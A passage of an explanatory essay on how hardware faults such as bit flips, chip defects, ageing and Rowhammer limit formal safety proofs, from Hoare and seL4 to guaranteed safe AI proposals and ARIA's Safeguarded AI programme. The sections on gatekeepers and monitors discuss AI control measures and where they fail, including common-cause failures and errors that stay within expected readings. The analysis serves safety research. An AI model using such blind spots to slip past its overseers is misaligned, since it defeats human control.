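# Hardware faults and the limits of provable guarantees for deployed AI systems

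## What does a proof about a computer system establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and processors. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, would extend it to artificial intelligence. Such a proof covers a mathematical description of the system, but the system runs on a physical machine, which sometimes computes wrong results because a circuit has worn out or a stray particle has changed a stored 0 into a 1. Attackers can sometimes cause these errors deliberately. How much does a safety proof guarantee when the chip may compute wrongly?

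Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long calculations containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly. Using the trained network is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Nearly all of the work in training and inference is multiplying large matrices, so developers run it on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs designed for that kind of calculation.

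### A small program and its proof

The method is easiest to see on a program of a few lines. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, used one that divides a whole number x by another, y, through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
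    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

When the program divides 7 by 2, r goes from 7 to 5, then 3, then 1, while q goes from 0 to 3. The quotient is 3 and the remainder is 1.

A proof about the program first needs a model of how the program runs. In Hoare's model, the variables hold whole numbers that obey nine axioms of arithmetic, and a few rules fix what assignments, sequences and loops do. The proof also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property to prove. Here the specification is that when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. Hoare wrote claims of this kind in the form P{Q}R, meaning that if P is true before the program Q starts, R is true when it finishes.

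The proof shows that the equation x = r + y × q holds before and after every pass through the loop. It holds when the loop begins, because r is then x and q is 0. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterward, because the pass lowers r by y and raises q by 1. The right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y × (1 + q), which equals r + y × q. The loop ends only when y is larger than r, and both halves of the specification are then true. This argument covers every pair of inputs at once, while testing would cover one pair at a time.

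Even here, the specification does not require the program to finish, so the theorem is still true when y is 0 and the loop runs forever. Hoare described the proved property as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines, which a reader can check by eye. Proofs about real systems can have millions of steps, so people use a proof checker, a program that accepts a finished proof only if each step follows by the permitted rules. The rules must be sound, meaning that they never lead from true statements about the model to a false one. Soundness does not guarantee that the model accurately describes the machine.

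The proof checker also runs on hardware, and critics have argued that this leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the usual answer that a checker can be a small program, which makes it comparatively easy to verify. Anyone who doubts a proof can also check it again on another machine, whereas a deployed system usually computes a result once and acts on it.

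Hoare's rules assume that a variable keeps its value until the program assigns it a new one. Suppose a computer is dividing 7 by 2 and one bit of the remainder r flips after the first subtraction, changing r from 5 (101 in binary) to 1 (001). The loop stops because 1 is smaller than 2, and the program returns quotient 1, remainder 1. The remainder is smaller than the divisor, as it should be, but 1 + 2 × 1 is 3, not 7. Every line of the proof is still correct, but the machine no longer behaves like the model the proof is about.

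The proof establishes that if the hardware assumption H holds, meaning that the machine behaves as its model says, then the property P holds. If H fails, the theorem is still true, but P may or may not hold. Hoare treated the way a computer handles numbers too large for it as an additional axiom, which a programmer who relies on it has to state as a precondition. He expected that proofs about the program, the compiler and the hardware would together give a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

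### The seL4 kernel

An operating-system kernel allocates memory and processor time and keeps other programs from interfering with one another, so a mistake in it can undermine every program that runs on it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel always follows its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct.

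The seL4 project has since proved that, for some configurations, the binary code that the processor runs does what the C code does, so the proofs for those configurations no longer assume that the compiler is correct. It has also proved security properties for some configurations, such as that a program running on top of the kernel cannot modify data without authorisation or learn information from another program without permission.

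Whatever must still work correctly for these conclusions to hold of a real computer makes up the trusted base. The kernel's makers set out most of it in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Part of the trusted base | What the makers take for granted |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Nobody has tampered with it, it works as the formal model predicts, and it runs within its operating conditions |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel's assembly code manages them correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour |
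| Devices with direct access to memory | There are none, or they do not misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel |
| Assembly code | About 340 lines, on ARM processors, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and bring it into a consistent initial state |
| Information channels (confidentiality proof only) | The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak, which the makers know to be untrue |

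The developers see a short, explicit list of assumptions as an advantage because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also think further proof work could in theory remove these assumptions. Even then, the proof would rest on some assumption about the physical world. If the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray alters memory, they write, "the correctness predictions of our proof do not apply".

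The proof has held up very well within its premises. The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no functional-correctness defect in the 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including code that rests on assumptions about the hardware. Researchers also spent about six processor-years trying to make CompCert, a verified compiler, produce wrong code. As of early 2011 they had not succeeded, although they had with every other compiler they tested. These records are strong evidence that verification removes design errors. They provide no evidence about hardware faults, because nobody would log a crash from a flipped bit as a defect in the code.

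### Fetzer's objection and the replies

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer used this limit to attack the field. He argued that "program" is ambiguous in the term "program verification". It can mean an algorithm, a logical structure whose properties deduction can settle, or a program in a running computer, which is part of a causal process whose behavior only experience can show. He concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was "not even a theoretical possibility".

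One of Fetzer's targets was Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise left out the quoted phrase when he cited the sentence in his 1989 survey of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to object. Barwise replied that "environment" was also ambiguous. If it means the physical surroundings of a running computer, Fetzer is right and no proof is possible. A proof is possible if it means a mathematical model of those surroundings, and the proof is as useful as the model is accurate.

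Ten computer scientists responded more harshly in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, since he had cited no one in the field who promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had promised just that. He then put his thesis in a milder form that left his opponents little to dispute: verification cannot guarantee a program's performance, and nobody should pursue it in the belief that it can.

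The more interesting replies were about how wide the gap is. Bevier, Smith and Young, whose letter Barwise summarises, argued that once one describes a computer down to its logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and its Boolean function is too small to matter. They thought that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. Dobson and Randell criticised both sides. They said that verification's supporters had oversold it, and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it works.

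Barwise's own diagnosis was a "Fallacy of Identification", the habit of confusing a model with the thing it models. Every theorem of applied mathematics depends on its model fitting the world, which nobody can prove, yet people rely on such theorems all the time. Barwise thought models of computers fit relatively well, because designers understand computers well. A computer's users and surroundings are much harder to model.

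McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, made a related distinction using a program that directs aircraft to land. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, and a mathematical proof can establish whether the program meets it. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radio links and pilots' obedience. A safety property for an AI system will usually be of the second kind. McCarthy acknowledged that machines sometimes fail, but wrote that programmers would be far better off if hardware failure were the usual reason programs go wrong.

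Lawrence Paulson replied to Fetzer at the time and returned to the argument decades later. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) holds that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He grants that programmers mostly do not plan for hardware failure, and that every such simplifying assumption needs attention, though not necessarily through a proof.

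This seems right. H is an empirical premise, like those of any engineering calculation, and that is no reason to give up on proofs. But the replies contain no measurement of the gap they call small. Whether it is small enough depends on how often hardware departs from its model and how many operations a system performs, and philosophical argument cannot establish either number.

### The VIPER processor

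Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, had joined Paulson in rejecting Fetzer's analysis, but she found a similar limit in her own work. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) describes her part in verifying VIPER, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control.

The designers described VIPER at several levels. The top level specifies how each instruction changes the memory and the visible registers. The next, the "major state" level, breaks each instruction into a sequence of events. Below that are the block model, which divides the processor into units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and then the logic gates. Cohn proved that the major state level agrees with the top level. That proof did not check the arithmetic, because both levels used the same expression for the arithmetic unit. She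 also derived the effect of every instruction in the block model, which took several million inference steps, but the comparison with the top level remained unfinished. As far as she knew, nobody had formally proved anything at or near the gate level.

Promotional material nevertheless offered "a proof that the chip conforms to" the specification. Cohn objected that one can observe and measure a chip but cannot prove anything about it. Verification compares two descriptions. It cannot prove that the first matches the designer's intention or that the second matches the silicon.

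She had evidence that this mattered in practice. The work exposed minor errors in VIPER's top-level specification and in the major state model, but the manufactured chips had none of them, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different design documents. Her own first formal version of the block diagram had two line names swapped, and she deduced plausible results from it before noticing the mistake by chance. According to a news report that Windley (1990) passed on, the chip's first commercial user, an Australian maker of railway signalling, threatened legal action over the claims made in its advertising.

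Cohn's results also had premises of the kind that H stands for. She had to assume that nobody reset the processor in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out was never triggered. The time-out handles memory failure, so the analysis did not cover the processor's behaviour during that kind of hardware fault. Such premises are explicit in the formal theorem, on the "if" side of an implication, but Cohn warned that they tend to be left out of informal summaries and advertisements.

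VIPER helps distinguish two claims within the hardware assumption. The first is that the chip's design matches the model. More detailed hardware proofs can support this claim, and Cohn hoped for proofs reaching from software down to the gates. The second is that a particular chip behaves as designed at a particular moment. No proof about the design can support this claim, because a broken chip has the same design as a working one.

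### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures when they describe breakdowns of the second kind, though the words are synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard taxonomy. In hardware, a fault is the physical cause, an error is the wrong internal value it produces, and a failure is wrong behaviour that someone outside the system can see. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* arranges them in a chain. A fault becomes active and produces an error, the error spreads until it produces a failure, and one component's failure can be a fault in the larger system that contains it.

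In the division program, the disturbance in the memory cell is the fault, the 1 stored where a 5 should be is the error, and the quotient of 1 that the program returns is the failure. A fault does not always lead to a failure. If the same bit of r had flipped before the program's first statement ran, the result would not have changed, because that statement overwrites r.

The same terms apply to a neural network. A defective memory cell in an accelerator is a fault, a wrong weight or activation is an error, and a wrong answer is a failure. A wrong activation normally disappears once the calculation that used it is over, but a wrong weight stays in place until someone reloads the model, and every calculation that uses it in the meantime starts from the wrong number. In training, a wrong intermediate result can pass into the weights and become part of the finished model. Any such error makes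 H false at once, but P becomes false only if the error leads to a failure that the specification rules out.

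## What do the proposals for provably safe AI say about hardware?

Proposals for provably safe AI depend more on the hardware assumption than the proof of a small kernel does, because their proponents want guarantees about events in the physical world. In the boldest of these proposals, *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Because no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, people would not have to trust such an AI, or even understand it, as long as they could check its proofs.

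### Proof-carrying code and compliant hardware

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may require a very capable AI. The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the Metamath library of formal mathematics that is 300 lines of code. People would write the checker and keep control of the specification, and AI would do most of the rest.

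The AI would produce proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without a valid one. Provable contracts would extend this check to physical actions. For example, a drone's secure hardware would let it take off only with a proof that the flight was safe. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the deployed programs to be ordinary software rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would write this software by extracting what a network has learned.

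The proposals compare their hardware restrictions to laws of physics. Running a forbidden program on compliant hardware would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and breaking a provable contract would be "provably physically impossible".

Early in their argument, Tegmark and Omohundro write that proofs can be checked with "inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". This is a reasonable premise for the checking itself, since anyone can repeat a check on another machine. But the check happens before the program runs. They suggest that an operating system could keep a record of the proofs it has checked, so that it would have to verify each program only once. The program might then run for months on thousands of accelerators. If a bit of its stored code flips during that time, the proof is still valid, but the machine is now running a different program from the one that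 passed. A reliable checker is therefore only a small part of what the guarantee needs, since the hardware running the program must also keep its code intact.

Tegmark and Omohundro also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a system without a safety proof is dangerous. A statement that is true in every structure obeying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, under the theorem. So if a safety property has no proof, some structure that obeys the axioms violates it, and a powerful adversary may find a way to cause the violation. But a proof rules out violations only in structures that obey the axioms, and a computer no longer obeys them once a bit in its memory flips.

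Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the hardware does not exist. Their appendix of research challenges includes building a framework for provably compliant hardware. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that a key difficulty is to bound the error in that approximation and turn it into a practical bound on behaviour. For instance, a processor handles continuous voltages, which its digital description treats as exact 0s and 1s. Tegmark and Omohundro want the gap between the physical system and its description measured, though some of Fetzer's critics had thought it too small to matter.

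Another challenge is tamper detection, since the security of the whole scheme "rests on the hardware that checks proofs". Ideally, a proof would show that a device detects every physically possible attack. The device might have sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and electric and magnetic fields, and a precise rule for when to warn other devices or erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that a device that disables itself gives attackers an easy way to put it out of action. They also want sensors with provably valid readings and chips that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws. John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts dealt with random failures, and they want it extended to deliberate attacks.

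The guarantee in the main argument therefore depends on results that the appendix lists as unsolved. This makes "provably physically impossible" a description of a goal, though that is no objection to the research programme.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader and more cautious proposal with 15 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches that combine three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to each command, the specification might cap the probability of a blackout, and the verifier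 would check the AI's commands against both.

Under the definition, the guarantee is supposed to cover an AI agent together with "other physical, hardware, and software components". The world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and overstate any it cannot describe exactly. A chip error that makes the grid controller send a dangerous command is such an effect. On a strict reading, hardware faults therefore belong in the world model, whereas the makers of seL4 left them out of their proof by explicitly assuming that the hardware works correctly.

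The paper's examples do not go that far. In one, an AI allocates computing power in a data centre, and its world model includes "cryptographically secured hardware" but not hardware that computes wrongly.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column of this table applies their scale to a processor:

| Level | World model | Applied to a processor |
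|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nobody states how the chip may go wrong |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot inspect | A neural network imitates the chip |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | The generator proposes models of chip faults, and engineers compare them with known ones |
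| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers audit a model of which faults occur and how often |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof shows that the digital description covers everything physics allows the chip to do |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof shows that the system is safe whatever the chip does |

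Tegmark and Omohundro have Level 4 in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues think it is possible in principle, because the best current theories of physics appear to be completely accurate within certain domains. A specification can require the system to stay within those domains. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest building the model from layers of approximation, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

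They also note that even a perfect model of physical laws would not be enough, because outcomes depend on initial conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Physical laws likewise allow both sound transistors and ones with manufacturing defects, so somebody has to measure a particular processor to find out which kind it contains.

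Level 5, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest engineers may want to use to model sensors, still needs the hardware assumption. If the possible worlds include those in which the processor returns arbitrary results, hardly any useful property of a program holds in all of them. An engineer would have to exclude those worlds by assuming that the hardware works, or at least does not fail too badly.

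The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered after a finite amount of work. At level 9, it provides a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound can be zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check.

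All of these guarantees are relative to the world model, so a strong verifier cannot make up for a model that leaves out hardware faults. A grid controller could have a proved failure probability of zero and still cause a blackout because of a faulty chip. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the general problem and give a short formula for how confidence falls with every step at which the world model might be wrong.

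### Physical attacks and the proposed remedy

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already compromised formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They cite research on Rowhammer, a way of causing bit flips in memory.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that engineers write specifications down to the physical level, starting with simple sensors, actuators, memory devices and microprocessors. Each would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol "guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering". Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems and build the proof for each system on the proofs for its parts.

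As with VIPER, the proofs alone would not be enough, because they would cover only the design. The protocol for revealing failure is more promising because it concerns a particular chip at a particular moment. If it worked, it would turn a silent wrong result into a visible fault that the rest of the system could handle. But Dalrymple and colleagues do not describe such a protocol. A guarantee that it catches every failure would also need a premise about which failures are possible, since the protocol itself runs on hardware.

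### Gatekeepers and monitors

A gatekeeper lets an AI system's output take effect only if it passes a safety check, so the guarantee does not depend on the AI system's own hardware working correctly. Suppose a large neural network proposes a plan for the power grid together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a fault in one of its accelerators corrupts the plan. If the proof no longer holds for the corrupted plan, the gatekeeper rejects it. If the proof still holds, the plan is safe according to the world model, and the gatekeeper can accept it. The fault does not cause an unsafe command to go out in either case, although a rejected plan may leave the grid without instructions.

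The trusted base no longer includes the network's enormous calculation, which is a real advantage. It now contains the computer that checks the proof, the memory that holds the specification and world model, and the path that carries the approved command to the grid. An error in any of these could still let a dangerous command through, but the check is a small enough calculation that its operators can repeat it or run it on unusually reliable equipment.

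Omohundro defended gatekeepers in a comment on a later essay by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the GS AI paper. He wrote that the AI may run any computations but must deliver both a solution and a proof, and that the gatekeeper's check is "a simple and cheap operation". He added that proofs about software are enough against an attacker who can use only the intended digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device and proofs that go beyond today's common practice.

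The advantage disappears if engineers verify a controller in advance and then let it act without checking each output, because a fault in the running controller can affect the world directly. Dalrymple and colleagues include this approach in the GS AI family too, and proof-carrying code works the same way.

Partly for that reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring while the system runs. A monitor would compare observations with the world model and disable the AI if the two did not match. Some systems cannot simply stop. A self-driving car, for example, would need a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Developers could also deploy an AI for a limited period and shut it down at the end unless the verifier approves it again.

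A monitor that compares measurements with predictions can detect a hardware fault by its effects. If a chip error makes the controller overload a power line, the line's temperature will differ from the prediction. The monitor will miss an error that leaves every measurement within the expected range, and it may detect others only after the damage has begun.

### The defective transistor

Andrew Dickson raised the hardware problem in an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. He used the example of NASA's Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. Dickson pointed out that this did not guarantee the landing itself, because the program could still have failed due to a short circuit or "a defective transistor inside the Lander's computer". He also asked how anyone with a proof about a machine could know that the proof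 describes the machine in front of them, and that the machine has no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification as one tool among several, made a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argued that someone who tackles the safety problem with a world model, a specification and a verifier has "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. By this argument, the defective transistor in Dickson's example is missing from the world model, and verification doesn't help anyone notice the omission.

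*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This is imprecise, but if the temperature does stay below 50, any conclusion that depends only on that limit holds. A model that allows for everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, is a sound over-approximation. Proofs from such a model apply to the real system and don't require complete data about initial conditions.

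For a processor, a sound over-approximation would have to include every wrong result that the chip might produce. To be useful, it must also be narrow enough to allow proofs about the software. A model that allows any operation to return any value at any time covers the real chip, but almost nothing about the software follows from it. A narrower model might allow at most one bit flip per run. Hoare's division program would then fail its specification, because a single flip can make its result wrong. Its designers would have to change the program or settle for a statement about how likely the flip is.

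Ammann also describes an option between complete certainty and a rough estimate, in which a verifier proves an upper bound on a probability. For example, it could prove that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding a given temperature. She writes that GS AI does not promise "100% safety". Such a bound answers Dickson's objection in principle, since it could include the chance of a rare hardware failure. But the bound would have to be valid for the chip in use, at its age and under its workload. An average over many chips is not enough, because a chip with a defect may go wrong far more often than the average.

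It is harder to assign probabilities to deliberate faults, because an attacker decides when they happen. Ammann's framework also allows for outcomes to which the model assigns no probability, and the proof must then hold whichever of them occurs. A hardware model could treat faults this way whenever an attacker has the access needed to cause them, but the proof would be harder.

Ammann's reply ends with what happens when the model is wrong. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this simplification is, but a monitor could detect when real data departed from it and switch to a backup controller. Ammann also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. The verifier only has to show that the system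 stays in states from which the simple controller can recover, not that the advanced controller is always safe. If two more steps under the advanced controller would take the system out of those states, the simple controller takes over at the next step.

This could work well against hardware faults if the prediction, the switch and the simple controller keep working when the advanced controller's chip fails. If they share a processor or a power supply with it, a single cause could disable them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The hardware model would also have to describe how faults in different parts are related.

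In a comment under the essay, Hatfield-Dodds called run-time monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". On hardware, at least, Ammann has the stronger argument, because it makes sense both to prove a property under the hardware assumption and to watch for signs that the assumption has failed. Hatfield-Dodds has a stronger case in asking for evidence, and in the same comment called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible", described the agenda as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought this was unfair to a research programme less than a year old.

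Nobody in this exchange has supplied the hardware model that the reply needs. Tegmark and Omohundro list it as an open challenge, Dalrymple and colleagues describe the components that would contain it, and Ammann's examples are about temperatures, table tennis and viruses. Ammann answers Dickson's question about the machine in front of us by saying that cryptographic methods can confirm that a proof belongs to a specified system and that nobody has changed it since. A digital signature can show which software a computer has loaded, but not whether the processor adds correctly. Ammann accepts that "we also need to be able to trust the hardware itself", and counts verified hardware among the foundations of almost any high-assurance application.

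So Ammann's answer has the right form, because hardware faults are a kind of uncertainty and a guarantee can include them. But the strength of that guarantee would depend on facts about chips that none of these arguments includes.

### Testing depends on the same chips

Hardware faults are a problem for testing as well as for proof, because developers test a model for dangerous behaviour on some accelerators and later deploy it on others, which may have different defects. Ammann argues more generally that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the real world, and that GS AI at least makes them explicit.

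One advantage of tests is that they run on real machines. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without help from its test driver, which suggests a failure rate below about one per million miles in similar conditions. That estimate reflects any hardware errors during the drive, which a proof about an idealised processor leaves out. But the test is unlikely to reveal errors much rarer than one per million miles, and it is weak evidence about another vehicle whose chip has a defect.

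The stronger a safety claim is, the more the hardware matters. If tests show only that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, a hardware failure once in a billion uses makes no practical difference, but it would falsify a claim that the system never fails.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, first author on the GS AI paper, launched the programme. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

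The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had planned an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools, but he now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled the competition and widened the toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to other areas, including software and hardware verification.

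Ammann has since become programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for AI applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus. When the change of director was announced, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first areas of application.

The revised thesis of May 2026 confirms the retreat from the original goal. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She also writes that when AI produces proofs in bulk, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people therefore need to audit carefully. A small checker can catch a mistake in a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it cannot catch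 a false assumption. For the hardware assumption in particular, an auditor can tell by reading whether it is clearly stated, but has to measure the chips to find out whether it is true.

The thesis lists hardware among its possible applications, with examples that include verifying processors, checking that a chip's circuit description matches its architectural specification, and verifying firmware against a model of the hardware. Each of these compares one description with another, as Cohn did with VIPER. They would support the claim that a chip's design is correct, but the list doesn't include chips that stop behaving as designed.

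In the same month, ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). It planned to fund three to six teams to build verified software components and one independent team to attack them. ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code through the binary and the processor's instruction set to the hardware, because attackers can work at any layer below the verified one. It acknowledges that this is not feasible with existing tools. Instruction sets, for instance, are usually specified only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that people discover when two implementations behave differently. One reason for funding the attacking team is that the trusted base "may contain assumptions that fail in deployment".

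Physical faults are mostly outside the scope of ARIA's call, which is limited to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires". It excludes physical side channels, through which a device leaks information by effects such as its power consumption. One suggested project, a verified server for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, explicitly excludes hardware.

Another suggested project, similar to a gatekeeper, would make every output of an AI system, including its requests to use tools, pass through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that the checks are correct. This claim is modest and achievable, though it too would hold only on a machine that follows the verified path.

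ARIA meant to choose the first teams by the end of July 2026. A further round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. As of November, ARIA had not announced any of the successful teams. It names 22 projects that it funds on the mathematical theory behind the toolkit, but none is a hardware verification project.

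## What goes wrong in a chip, and how is it modelled?

A guarantee that allows for hardware faults needs a fault model, a set of assumptions about which faults can occur, where, how many and how often. The proposals for guaranteed safe AI do not supply one. Engineers who test chips use several fault models, all much simpler than the physical events they represent.

### Physical causes

A chip represents each bit electrically, as charge on a tiny capacitor in main memory (DRAM) or as a high or low voltage in a logic circuit. Transistors are switches that combine bits into results, and storage elements called flip-flops record those results at every tick of a clock. Errors occur when stored charge changes, a transistor or wire does not work as designed, or a result arrives after the tick.

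Radiation from outside the circuit causes some faults. Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and some of these reach the ground. A neutron has no charge and cannot upset a circuit by itself, but it can release charged particles if it hits an atom in the chip. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit charged particles directly. A charged particle frees electrons along its path through the silicon, and if enough charge collects at one point, the bit there flips. This is called a soft error because the hardware is undamaged and rewriting the value corrects it. The neutron flux roughly doubles with each 1,000 metres of altitude in the lower atmosphere, and these flips can be more than 300 times as frequent in aircraft as at sea level.

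Manufacturing defects, such as an unwanted connection between two wires, affect individual chips in different ways. Manufacturers test every chip, but Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues used data from Google's data centres in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) and found that defective chips get through at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. Testing a chip for more than a few minutes is usually too expensive. Some defects are marginal, meaning they cause errors only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and trying every combination would take far too long. Even when Google sent suspicious chips back for close analysis, the vendors could not reproduce any wrong behaviour in 36 percent of them.

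Chips also age with use. Voltage and heat gradually make transistors switch more slowly, and designers leave margins of voltage and speed to allow for this. It is less clear how much ageing contributes to today's errors. Mitra and colleagues think errors that begin in the field come mainly from weak chips that deteriorate early, rather than from ordinary wear-out, because the errors usually appear well before the end of a chip's expected life. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A quarter of the cases appeared in testing before deployment, and 40 percent appeared around a year after it. They conclude that the cause was cumulative degradation, not manufacturing defects.

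A chip whose first error appears late may still have been defective from the start, because a defect can go unnoticed until some workload triggers it. However, the error rates of these GPUs typically rose over time, which suggests that they were deteriorating. The two accounts may partly describe the same chips under different names. On either account, a chip that passes every test today may produce wrong results next year.

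Timing errors can occur in a chip with no defect. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and heat can slow them too, so a result may not be ready when the clock ticks. The flip-flop then records an old or unfinished value. *CREATE* (2026), which concerns AI systems that control robots, simulates this in an array of small multipliers and adders like those in an accelerator. The simulation often produced large errors in the high-order bits, which matter most to the size of the result. Binary addition carries from right to left, as addition on paper does, so the highest bits often have to wait for the longest chain of carries.

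Finally, memory cells can disturb one another. DRAM cells are packed so tightly that repeatedly accessing one row can make charge leak in neighbouring rows, flipping bits in data that the program never accessed. Rowhammer attacks exploit this effect, and newer, denser chips are more susceptible to it.

### How long a fault lasts

A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, occurs once and does not persist. A permanent fault stays in the hardware. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often with changes in workload or temperature. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in language model training, intermittent and permanent faults often come from hidden defects, ageing, or voltage and clock settings that leave too little margin.

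A permanent fault can cause intermittent errors. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ITHICA* by simulating a simple open-source processor. They fixed one signal at 1, so that the processor always treated the first input of an instruction as ready. Their program then loaded two numbers from memory and multiplied them twice with the same instruction. The first multiplication started before one of the numbers had arrived and used 0 in its place. The number had arrived by the second multiplication, which gave the correct product.

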